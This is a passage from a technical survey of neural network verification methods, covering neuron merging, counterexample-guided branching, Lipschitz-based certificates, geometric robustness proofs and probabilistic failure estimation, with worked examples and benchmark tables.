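The largest savings are 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet, both on MNIST at radius 0.03. On the easiest problems, NARv with Marabou took longer than Marabou alone.

On ACAS Xu, the older method took between 12.6 and 27.6 times as long as NARv on average, which Liu and colleagues report as a speed-up of 11.6 to 26.6 times. Both methods used Marabou, with a limit of one hour. At the largest radius, 0.04, NARv solved 886 of 900 problems, while the older method solved 327 with a cautious start and 233 with full merging. NARv's final networks had 229 hidden neurons on average, compared with 300 in the original networks. The older method's final networks had 884 and 684 respectively, and Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to its fourfold copying of neurons.

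### Reducing the network during the analysis

Other tools merge neurons that behave alike, whatever their weights. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons whose outputs are nearly the same on sample inputs, keeps one representative of each group and adds the others' outgoing weights to its own. Liu and colleagues point out that DeepAbstract has no refinement step for when a counterexample is spurious.

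*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) reduces a network in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that encloses the reachable values of each layer in a set. CORA groups neurons with similar bounds, removes them and adds their possible contribution to the next layer's biases, which become intervals. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025), which proposes checkable proofs for such reductions, gives an example with three neurons. Two always output 0, and the third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11 and has an outgoing weight of −5, so removing all three adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the next bias.

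This resembles freezing, except that CORA keeps both ends of the range. In the worked example, removing the first neuron leaves the interval [0, 1] plus ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), which is again at most 3. Because the interval covers errors in both directions, CORA does not have to determine whether a neuron raises or lowers the final output, so it makes no copies. If the reduced network is too coarse for a proof, CORA restores some of the detail.

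CORA normally encloses the values in zonotopes, which take a lot of computation in wide layers. To decide which neurons to remove, it first runs quick interval arithmetic up to the next activation functions. It then computes the zonotope only for the remaining neurons. Because the reduction happens during the analysis, it can speed up the computation of bounds even if no case splitting follows.

### Branch and bound as refinement

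The linear relaxation in α,β-CROWN is a simplified model too, and each split of a neuron makes it more exact. In March 2026 Jingyang Li, Fu Song and Guoqiang Li argued in *Counterexample Guided Branching* that this is already an abstraction-refinement loop, but a wasteful one, because the usual rules for choosing the next split ignore the spurious counterexample that each failed proof yields.

They illustrate the problem with two unstable neurons that affect the output equally. The input of neuron A ranges over [−2, 18] and that of neuron B over [−4, 4]. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split A. Suppose that at the spurious counterexample A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The upper lines are 0.9z + 1.8 for A and 0.5z + 2 for B, so

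- A's line is at 9, where the ReLU outputs 8, an error of 1;
- B's line is at 2, where the ReLU outputs 0, an error of 2.

Splitting B removes twice as much error as splitting A. A rule based on the largest possible error, which is 1.8 for A and 2 for B, would also choose B, so the counterexample doesn't affect the choice here. If B's input were 3, for example, its error would be only 0.5, and the counterexample would show that A is the better choice.

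The rule that Li and colleagues propose gives each unstable neuron the score

|a| × (upper line − ReLU), measured at the spurious counterexample,

where a is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound on the margin. The score is 0 if a is positive, because the bound then uses the neuron's lower line, whose slope α can still adjust.

The second small network from the earlier sections, with output 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y), shows what the score measures. Its lower bound was 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6, which reaches its minimum of 21.2 at (4, 4.5). The real output there is 21.5. The ReLU receives −0.5 and outputs 0, while the upper line gives 0.3. The neuron's coefficient is −1, so its score is 0.3, which equals the difference between the bound and the real output. In a larger network, this difference is the sum of all the neurons' errors at the counterexample, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient.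 A neuron's score is therefore the part of the difference that splitting it would remove at that point, leaving aside the part that α can reduce.

Li and colleagues built the rule into α,β-CROWN. They compared it with filtered smart branching, which is α,β-CROWN's standard rule, and with BaBSR, which estimates the benefit of each split from bounds the verifier already has. The table gives the average number of branches and average time per problem.

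| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample-guided | Filtered smart branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The new rule clearly beats BaBSR on two networks and loses on the other two. On CIFAR-10 Wide it is at least as fast on 93% of the problems, but its trees on a few hard problems are so large that its average is worse. Filtered smart branching needs the fewest branches on all four networks and the least average time on three. The new rule has a lower median time than filtered smart branching on every network, so it is faster on a typical problem but slower on the hardest ones.

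Two further experiments test the parts of the rule separately. Measuring the errors at the centre of the input region instead of at the counterexample raised the average number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 on CIFAR-10 Wide, but made little difference on CIFAR-10 Deep (11 against 8). Ignoring the lower-line errors had a much larger effect. On the CIFAR-10 Wide problems that both versions solved, verification took 1,334 branches on average when the score included these errors, against 227 when it left them out. Most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring errors that optimising α can fix, and less from using the counterexample.

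### Why merging has not displaced branch and bound

The leading tools at VNN-COMP use linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU, and none of the results for merging come from networks as large as the ones these tools handle. Liu and colleagues' largest test network has 600 hidden neurons, and Marabou combined with NARv still averaged more than four hours per problem at radius 0.004. α,β-CROWN solves most of the CIFAR-100 problems on networks with millions of parameters in under 100 seconds each. The problems and machines differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

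One reason is that merging can introduce errors where a linear relaxation has none. The two-input classifier from the first section has the margin 3z₃ + z₄ − 1, with z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂). A lower bound on the margin needs the smaller incoming weights, so merging z₃ and z₄ gives

4·ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂) − 1.

At radius 0.25 around (1, 0), no neuron is unstable, so the network is linear there and CROWN's bound is exact. The lowest margin is 6.5, at (0.75, 0.25). The merged network's margin at the same point is −1, a false alarm. This network has only four hidden neurons, so there is little to merge, while a large network may contain many neurons that are nearly alike. But at the small radii common in image verification, most neurons are often stable. Branch and bound never has to split stable neurons, so merging them loses accuracy for little gain.

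Hardware probably matters as well. α,β-CROWN uses a GPU to process batches of subproblems that all share the network's weights. But undoing a merge changes the weights, so the verifier has to recompute its bounds for a new network.

Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, are also an obstacle because they apply one small set of weights at every position in the image, and merging neurons one pair at a time breaks that pattern. Liu and colleagues note that such a network can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but this makes it much larger. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents a version of the method for convolutional networks.

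NARv did, however, help most on hard problems. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.004, it raised the number of problems solved from zero to seven. Merging also hasn't been tested fairly with a fast verifier. Liu and colleagues chose Marabou because they considered it the most efficient tool in VNN-COMP 2021, but α,β-CROWN won that competition. They acknowledge that they did not test NARv with verifiers based on abstract interpretation, which include those that use linear bounds. The large savings therefore show that merging helps solvers that slow down sharply as neurons are added, but it is still unknown whether it would help α,β-CROWN.

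### One method or two

Pulina and Tacchella's distinction between triggered and guided refinement fits the history of branch and bound well. A negative bound has always triggered a split, and in 2026 Li and colleagues used the counterexample to guide the choice of which neuron to split. Their description is accurate in that both methods check an over-approximation, test the counterexample on the real network and then remove some of the error.

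Undoing a merge produces one larger network for the same region, while splitting a neuron produces two problems, each with the full network on part of the region. In the worst case, undoing merges restores the original network, and another complete verifier has to do all the case splitting, which branch and bound does itself. A spurious counterexample can also remain after a split, because the errors of other neurons may keep the bound negative at the same point, whereas NARv keeps refining until the counterexample is gone.

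One method simplifies the network and the other simplifies its activation functions, so a verifier could combine them by using linear bounds and neuron splits to check each merged network. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed investigating such combinations in future work.

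## Properties of the whole mapping: Lipschitz bounds and image transformations

An operator is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. A classifier's scoring function is an operator, and a proof about the whole function, such as a limit on how fast its scores can change, can establish the safety of many decisions at once. An image rotation is also an operator, and safety can mean that the class stays the same under every rotation up to some angle.

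### The regularity that Mallat described

Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, asks how a network can learn from so few examples. The number of samples needed to cover a d-dimensional space evenly grows exponentially with d. Learning from fewer samples can work only if the function to be learned is regular, meaning that it varies in restricted ways.

One such restriction is that each step be contractive, meaning that it never moves two inputs further apart. ReLU is contractive because |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| is at most |a − b|, and multiplying by a layer's weights is contractive if it never lengthens a vector. Mallat notes that when the weights are not contractive, small perturbations can grow from layer to layer. A network that maps every image to zero would also be contractive, so he also requires separation, meaning that images of different classes must stay at least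 some fixed distance apart in every layer.

Another restriction is symmetry. A transformation is a local symmetry if small enough versions of it never change the class. Shifting an image has only two parameters, so Mallat adds small deformations, which move each point u of the image by its own displacement g(u). Nobody knows in advance how large a deformation can be without changing the class, because a bend that leaves one handwritten digit intact can turn another into a different digit.

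The result that looks most useful for verification concerns stability to deformations. Let Φ(x) be the list of numbers that a network computes from image x before a final classifier turns it into scores. For a network with fixed filters, Mallat gives the inequality

‖Φ(deformed x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · m · (2⁻ᴶ · max|g| + max|∇g|) · ‖x‖,

leaving out a term for the second derivatives of g. Here max|g| is the longest displacement, and max|∇g| measures how much the displacement varies from point to point, which is zero for a pure shift. The network averages over a width of 2ᴶ pixels, m counts its nonlinear stages, and C is a constant. With an averaging width of 32, a one-pixel shift contributes only 1/32 to the bracket, however much it changes the pixel values.

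This bound could be turned into a symbolic verifier of the kind that Huang and colleagues asked about. Suppose the final classifier is linear and gives class c the weights w_c. The margin over class j then falls by at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the right-hand side, so the deformation cannot change a decision with a larger margin. No published verifier appears to work this way. The theorem states that some C exists but does not give its value, which a certificate needs. Sharp edges are also a problem. According to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016), one later bound of this type grows in proportion to the image's bandwidth, roughly its fineness of detail, and becomes void when the bandwidth is large. That paper proves a better bound for simplified images made of smooth areas with sharp boundaries.

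The larger obstacle is that the inequality covers only scattering networks, whose filters are wavelets (short wave patterns of various widths and orientations) chosen before training. Ordinary classifiers learn their filters, and nothing guarantees that these are stable. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) therefore measures deformation stability in trained networks and relates it to their performance, but measurements on sample deformations don't prove stability under other deformations. Verification uses only the contraction part of Mallat's account.

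### A safe radius from one number

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. DeepGame used such a limit to cover the gaps between its grid points. For an L2 region it also gives a certificate without any grid:

1. If the image moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most L·d.
2. The margin over class j is s_c − s_j. It falls fastest if the whole movement goes equally into lowering s_c and raising s_j. Each then changes by L·d/√2, so the margin falls by √2·L·d.
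3. A decision with margin m is therefore safe at every distance below m/(√2·L).

Running the network once gives the margin, so if L is known, the certificate takes almost no further computation. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that every standard feed-forward network has a finite L, but its value is still unknown after training.

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant L is the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a layer's weights is their spectral norm, the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1. Three layers of spectral norm 2 give L ≤ 8. With a margin of 3, the safe radius is 3/(√2 · 8), or about 0.27. If the true constant were 2, the radius would be 1.06. The bound is tight only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous one did, which rarely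 happens, and the overestimate grows multiplicatively with depth.

The two-input classifier from the first section is small enough to check by hand. Its layers have spectral norms of 1.41, 3.62 and 2.41, so L is at most 12.4. The margin at (1, 0) is 12, which gives a safe radius of 0.69. The steepest slope of the margin anywhere is 15.8, and dividing 12 by this slope gives a radius of 0.76. The nearest change of class is at (1/6, 1/6), an L2 distance of 0.85 away. Even the best possible constant gives too small a radius, because the margin does not fall at its steepest rate all the way to that point.

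The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. A classifier with one input and the margin 1 + 100·ReLU(x − 2) never changes class, because the margin is never below 1. But the margin rises steeply above x = 2, which makes its Lipschitz constant 100 and the certified radius at x = 0 only 0.01. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified radius. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and an infinite safe radius. It contracts as well as any network can but fails Mallat's separation condition. That condition refers to the true classes, so checking it raises the specification problem again.

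### Tighter constants: LipSDP

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* that calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. LipSDP, introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), computes an upper bound that is usually much tighter than the product of the individual layers' bounds. It relies on two properties of a ReLU: its output never falls when its input rises, and never changes by more than the input does.

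A network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows the gain. Its true constant is 1. Both layers have spectral norm √2, so the product gives 2. Now let x change by a, and let the two ReLU outputs change by p and q. The first ReLU's input changes by a and the second's by −a, so

p(a − p) ≥ 0 and q(−a − q) ≥ 0.

The following identity holds for all a, p and q:

a² − (p + q)² = (a − p + q)² + 2p(a − p) + 2q(−a − q).

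No term on the right can be negative, so the output change p + q is at most a. This proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is exact.

In a larger network, each neuron's inequality gets its own multiplier. Finding the multipliers that prove the smallest possible L is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so it soon becomes too large. Xue and colleagues split the matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and helps most in deep networks. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP methods as much less scalable than multiplying layer norms.

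### Searching with a Lipschitz bound: DeepGO

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can give too loose a bound near a particular image, where the network may be much flatter. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) combines a Lipschitz constant with many runs of the network. Its tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest values that an output can take in an input region.

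Suppose one input varies over a range of length 1, and the margin is 6 at both ends and changes by at most K = 16 per unit. In the middle the margin could be as low as 6 − 16 × 0.5 = −2, so DeepGO runs the network there next. If the margin there is 5, the lowest possible value in either half is 5.5 − 16 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the whole range is safe. The lower bound is a sawtooth function, and each run at its lowest point raises it.

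With several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. For each value of the first input that it tries, it searches over the second, and so on. If every level took ten runs, eight inputs would take 10⁸ runs. As with DLV, the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs that may change, not with the number of neurons. For a network with two inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds on a laptop. SHERLOCK, a tool based on constraint solving, took almost eight minutes on a faster machine, and Reluplex timed out.

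On digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let eight pixels take any value from black to white. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence in the correct class never fell below 74.4%, so no setting of those pixels could change the classification. For an image of a 9 and a deeper network, confidence in the correct class fell to 1.8%, and the network classified the image as an 8.

These guarantees depend on K being large enough. To speed up the search, DeepGO can estimate K as the steepest slope between points it has already tried, multiplied by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, but the program stops after finitely many runs. It could therefore miss a narrow, steep dip between two sampled points, as DLV's grid could. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K the same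 way. Using a K proven to be large enough avoids this problem, but that K is usually larger than the estimate, so the search takes longer.

### Networks built to have constant 1

Engineers can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterwards. If every layer has constant 1, so does the network, whatever its depth. Such layers are usually built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Because these layers don't shrink vectors either, the product of the layer constants remains a tight bound on the network's constant.

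Ordinary training steps would soon destroy this property. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The first adds a penalty to the training objective, which keeps the weights close to orthogonal but not exactly so. The second trains free parameters θ and computes the weights from them with a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a layer with two neurons, this gives a rotation by an angle that training can set freely. The third changes the training step so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

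Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, take this third route and train networks of up to two billion parameters without convolutions. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image, so LipNeXt shifts some of its channels and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

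A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can certify only a tiny radius if its margins are tiny. Training therefore penalises any image whose margin is below √2·ε, where ε is the radius to be certified. Brau and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers on one image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but this margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The margin of a network with constant 1 falls slowly, and the certified radius is 0.24.

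The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, using the results Hu and colleagues report. In this comparison, neither network was trained on artificially generated images.

| Dataset and L2 radius | BRONet: accuracy / certified | LipNeXt: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.6% / 70.6% | 85.0% / 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 81.6% / 42.5% | 85.0% / 43.3% |
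| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 54.3% / 40.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% / 29.0% | 45.5% / 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 49.3% / 37.6% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | not reported | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Generated images help considerably. With them, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certifies 81.7% of images at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

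The radii are small. An L2 distance of 36/255 allows one pixel value to change by 36 grey levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two thirds of a level each. An L2 region needs a radius of 111/255 to contain the L∞ region of two grey levels, for which Kaulen's best network had a certified accuracy of 66%. For that kind of change, branch and bound still proves more, though it may need many minutes for an image that a Lipschitz bound certifies in one run. When the certified radius is too small, it doesn't show whether the image has a counterexample nearby or the bound is loose.

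Transformers do not fit this approach well. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the rate of change has no upper limit. Replacement layers with a finite Lipschitz constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also warn that the power method, commonly used to compute spectral norms, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

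### Changing the image with one or two parameters

In the second sense, an operator acts on the image, for example by rotating it. An L∞ region large enough to contain a slightly rotated photograph would also contain a vast number of noisy pictures that no camera would produce. The rotated versions alone form a curve in the space of images, parameterized by the angle.

The simplest case is a brightness change, which adds the same amount b to every pixel. Each pixel value is then a linear function of b, so the curve is a straight line until values reach black or white. For the input (1, 0), the two-input classifier receives (1 + b, b). The difference between the inputs is always 1, so z₂ is 1 and the margin never falls below 10. Changing the brightness therefore never changes the classification, although the classifier fails local robustness at an L∞ radius of 5/6.

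Rotation is harder because pixels move. To find the new value of a pixel, a program rotates its position back by the angle θ and takes a weighted average of the four original pixels around the point where it lands. The result is a bumpy function of θ. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced in 2019, encloses this function between two straight lines for each pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

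1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at some sampled angles and fits a line above these values and another below them, as close as possible on average.
2. It computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap between line and pixel value, since the lines may be wrong between the samples.
3. It moves the lines outwards far enough to cover the largest error that this constant allows.

For example, if an image shifts sideways by t pixels, with t between −0.5 and 0.5, a pixel of value 1 with black neighbours takes the value 1 − |t|. Samples at −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so the best upper line for them is flat at 0.75. This is too low at t = 0, where the pixel's value is 1. DeepG splits the range into two halves, with midpoints at −0.25 and 0.25. The pixel's value equals the line's at both midpoints and changes by at most 1 per unit of t. Since no point is more than 0.25 from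 a midpoint, raising the line by 0.25 makes it valid everywhere. The raised line exactly matches the pixel's peak value of 1.

The program adds the lines as an extra layer in front of the network, and a verifier such as CROWN bounds the margin. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the range of angles. This takes little compute because the angle is only one dimension, just as ReluVal's splitting worked on ACAS Xu because those networks have only five inputs. Cutting 60 degrees into steps of one degree gives 60 subproblems, regardless of the number of pixels.

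Cohen and colleagues developed Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's repeated optimisation with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. Both tools ran on the first 100 test images of each dataset, DeepG on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a GPU.

| Transformation | Accuracy without it | Proved | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
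| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

With one-degree steps, the rotation proof covers every MNIST image that the network classified correctly, but with six-degree steps it covers only 86%. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) presents PWL, a successor to DeepG that bounds each pixel value with piecewise linear functions. PWL proves 91% with six-degree steps but takes 28 seconds per image. Smaller steps with simple linear bounds were both faster and more precise.

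Verification results depend as much on how the network was trained as on the verifier. FGV, the tool from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), uses plain intervals, which are fast enough to compute during training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with those intervals, FGV and Super-DeepG each verify about 63% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees. On the network in the table, which had no such training, FGV does not get above 23%, even with steps of two millionths of a degree, while Super-DeepG verifies 65%. On a TinyImageNet classifier without geometric training, Super-DeepG verifies 18% for rotations up to 5 degrees.

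These proofs hold for the formula that rotates the image. A real camera that tilts by ten degrees also captures new scenery in the corners and fresh noise, which the proofs don't cover. Cohen and colleagues are aiming at runway detection, for which the method still has to be extended from classifiers to networks that locate objects.

### Any smooth deformation

Rotations and shifts are special cases of the deformations in Mallat's inequality. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to verifying the general case. It lets every pixel move by up to δ and requires the displacements of neighbouring pixels to differ by at most γ. These limits correspond to max|g| and max|∇g|, but the method doesn't use Mallat's inequality. It computes a set containing all the deformed images and passes that set to an ordinary verifier.

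Their toy network shows why smoothness is needed. Its margin is at least x₁ − x₀ − 0.125, where x₀ and x₁ are neighbouring pixels. With δ = 0.5, x₀ can be as high as 0.25 and x₁ as low as 0.25, so the bound is −0.125 and the proof fails. Let v and w be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. Linear bounds on the pixel values give

margin ≥ 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

This is still −0.125 when w is −0.5 and v is 0.5, but then the two neighbours each move half a pixel in opposite directions, which no smooth deformation does. With γ = 0.25, v is at most w + 0.25, so the margin is at least 0.0625.

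Ruoss and colleagues used the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The method cannot yet handle the large displacements that even a small rotation causes far from the centre, and they recommend DeepG for those. A full set of displacements has two parameters per pixel, so splitting each parameter's range is no longer feasible.

*DeformRS* (2021) certifies robustness to deformations with high probability, not certainty, by averaging the classifier's answers over random deformations. It reports a certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 pixels, measured as the L2 length of all pixel displacements taken together. Shifting a whole 28 × 28 image sideways by two pixels produces a displacement of length 2 × 28 = 56, far outside that radius.

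## The probability that a classifier fails in a region

A network that misclassifies one billionth of a region fails local robustness, and so does one that misclassifies half of it. A statistical property can tell them apart. It specifies a distribution over the inputs in the region and a tolerated rate p, and it holds if

P(a random input violates the specification) ≤ p.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a probabilistic definition of robustness because they considered worst-case robustness too strong for practical networks to satisfy.

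The two-input classifier from the first section has a failure probability of 0.96% in the L∞ region of radius 1 around (1, 0), if every point in the region is equally likely. At radius 0.9, the probability is 0.21%. The classifier is not locally robust at either radius, but if the maximum allowed failure probability p is 0.5%, it passes at radius 0.9 and fails at radius 1.

Local robustness is essentially the case p = 0. A network's scores change continuously, so an input with a negative margin has neighbours with negative margins, and together these have a positive probability if the distribution covers the whole region. In that case, a region that contains failures can have p = 0 only if all of them are exact ties.

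Average error is the failure probability over all the images a classifier may receive. An average of 1% over the regions around 100 images could come from a single region in which the classifier fails on every input. Checking each region's failure probability against a limit would reveal that region.

### What 1,000 random tests show

If the failure rate is q, the chance that N independent random inputs all pass is (1 − q)ᴺ. Suppose 1,000 inputs have passed. This result would have had a chance of less than 0.001 if

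(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ < 0.001, which means q > 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069.

The test therefore shows, at 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.7%. This confidence level means that a network with a higher failure rate would pass the test in fewer than one run in 1,000. The two-input classifier would pass about once in 16,000 runs at radius 1, but in 13% of runs at radius 0.9, where its failure rate is below the limit.

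The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of parameters or the activation function, so it applies to networks that no verifier can handle. But the number of passing tests required grows as 6.9/p, so a limit of one in a million takes 6.9 million tests and a limit of one in a billion takes 6.9 billion.

Proofs can reduce this number. Mangal and colleagues first use abstract interpretation to enclose all inputs that might fail, then concentrate their sampling there. If a verifier proves that inputs carrying 98% of the probability are safe, and 1,000 random inputs from the remaining 2% all pass, the failure rate is at most 0.7% of 2%, or 0.014%.

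Sampling can also be used inside the verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proved range of each neuron's input with a range estimated from samples. By the formula above, at most 0.7% of the region gives a value below the lowest of 1,000 samples, at 99.9% confidence. The formula does not limit how far below the lowest sample those values can fall, so the method adds an estimate from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. The narrower ranges give tighter linear bounds. The certified radii are up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, at a confidence of at least 99%, but the added radius may still contain counterexamples.

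### Estimating rare failures

A failure rate of one in a million takes about 100 million random inputs to estimate to within 10%. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting instead, a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for particle transmission. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

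1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and compute their margins.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the cut-off.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that raises its margin above the cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cut-off reaches zero, then count the failures.

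If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 3,000 of the last 10,000 inputs fail, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each round takes about ten million runs of the network, so plain sampling takes fewer runs when failures are common. But if failures are ten times rarer, this method needs only one more round, while plain sampling needs ten times as many inputs.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 have counterexamples and 328 do not. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and failed to find counterexamples for eight of the 172. They also ran multilevel splitting on an image classifier with two million parameters, where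 its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

A positive estimate comes with real counterexamples, which prove a violation, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the region has no failures. If no failure exists, the cut-off never reaches zero, so the program stops once its estimate falls below a chosen threshold. It can also stop there when failures do exist. Suppose the margin falls gently from 1 to 0.1 across the region, but drops below zero in a strip one billionth as wide as the region. The surviving inputs gather where the margin is near 0.1, and the search will probably miss the strip, even though the method can in principle estimate far smaller probabilities. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) mentions the same technique for estimating how often autonomous driving policies fail.

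### Adding up proved boxes

A verifier can bound the failure probability with certainty by dividing the region into boxes. The boxes in which it proves that every input fails give a lower bound on this probability, and the boxes it proves safe give an upper bound.

For the two-input classifier at radius 1, three safe boxes cover 98.2% of the square. One contains all points with x₁ above 1/6. The other two lie to its left and contain the points with x₂ above 1/3 and those with x₂ below −1/11. The margin is negative throughout the box with x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.2, which covers 0.4% of the square. The failure probability is therefore between 0.4% and 1.8%. Splitting the undecided 1.4% into smaller boxes narrows the range.

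*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for inputs with Gaussian noise. Its "probabilistic hulls" are boxes lined up with the distribution, so each one's probability is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities. The program repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box, samples points in it and discards most of those far from the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points, which cuts the box along one input at a time so that the points on each side have similar outputs. CROWN checks the resulting boxes. Cuts that follow the boundary leave large boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, whereas halving the longest edge often does not.

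Li and colleagues compared their program with ProbStar, an earlier tool that propagates sets through ReLU networks and tracks their probabilities. The table gives four of their nine results for property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks, which concerns a distant, slow intruder.

| Network | Probability of safety: Li and colleagues | Probability of safety: ProbStar | Time: Li and colleagues / ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|
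| 1-6 | 98.5–100% | 93.4–99.7% | 47 s / 316 s |
| 3-1 | 92.3–97.2% | 91.4–97.0% | 190 s / 274 s |
| 3-7 | 92.4–99.99% | 91.2–99.8% | 386 s / 465 s |
| 5-3 | 97.3–100% | 95.4–100% | 81 s / 145 s |

Across all nine networks, the gap between the limits is 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points for the new method and 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. The improvement comes entirely from the new method's higher values for the lower limit. ProbStar has the better upper limit on eight of the nine networks, so running both tools would give the narrowest range. ProbStar ran on a CPU and the new program on a GPU, so the running times reflect the hardware as well as the methods. Basic branch and bound did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours.

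These ranges still help compare the networks, which a yes-or-no verdict barely distinguishes because Reluplex had reported violations of property 2 in nearly all of them. Under the chosen distribution, network 1-6 is provably safer than network 3-1 because their ranges do not overlap.

The gaps grow quickly with the number of inputs. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they range from 8 to 65 percentage points, and a gap of 65 points gives almost no information about safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still become unmanageably large, which rules out photographs with thousands of pixels. Even on ACAS Xu, where they leave a box undecided only if its probability is below 0.001%, a gap of 1.5 points means that more than 1,500 undecided boxes remain.

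### Conformal prediction

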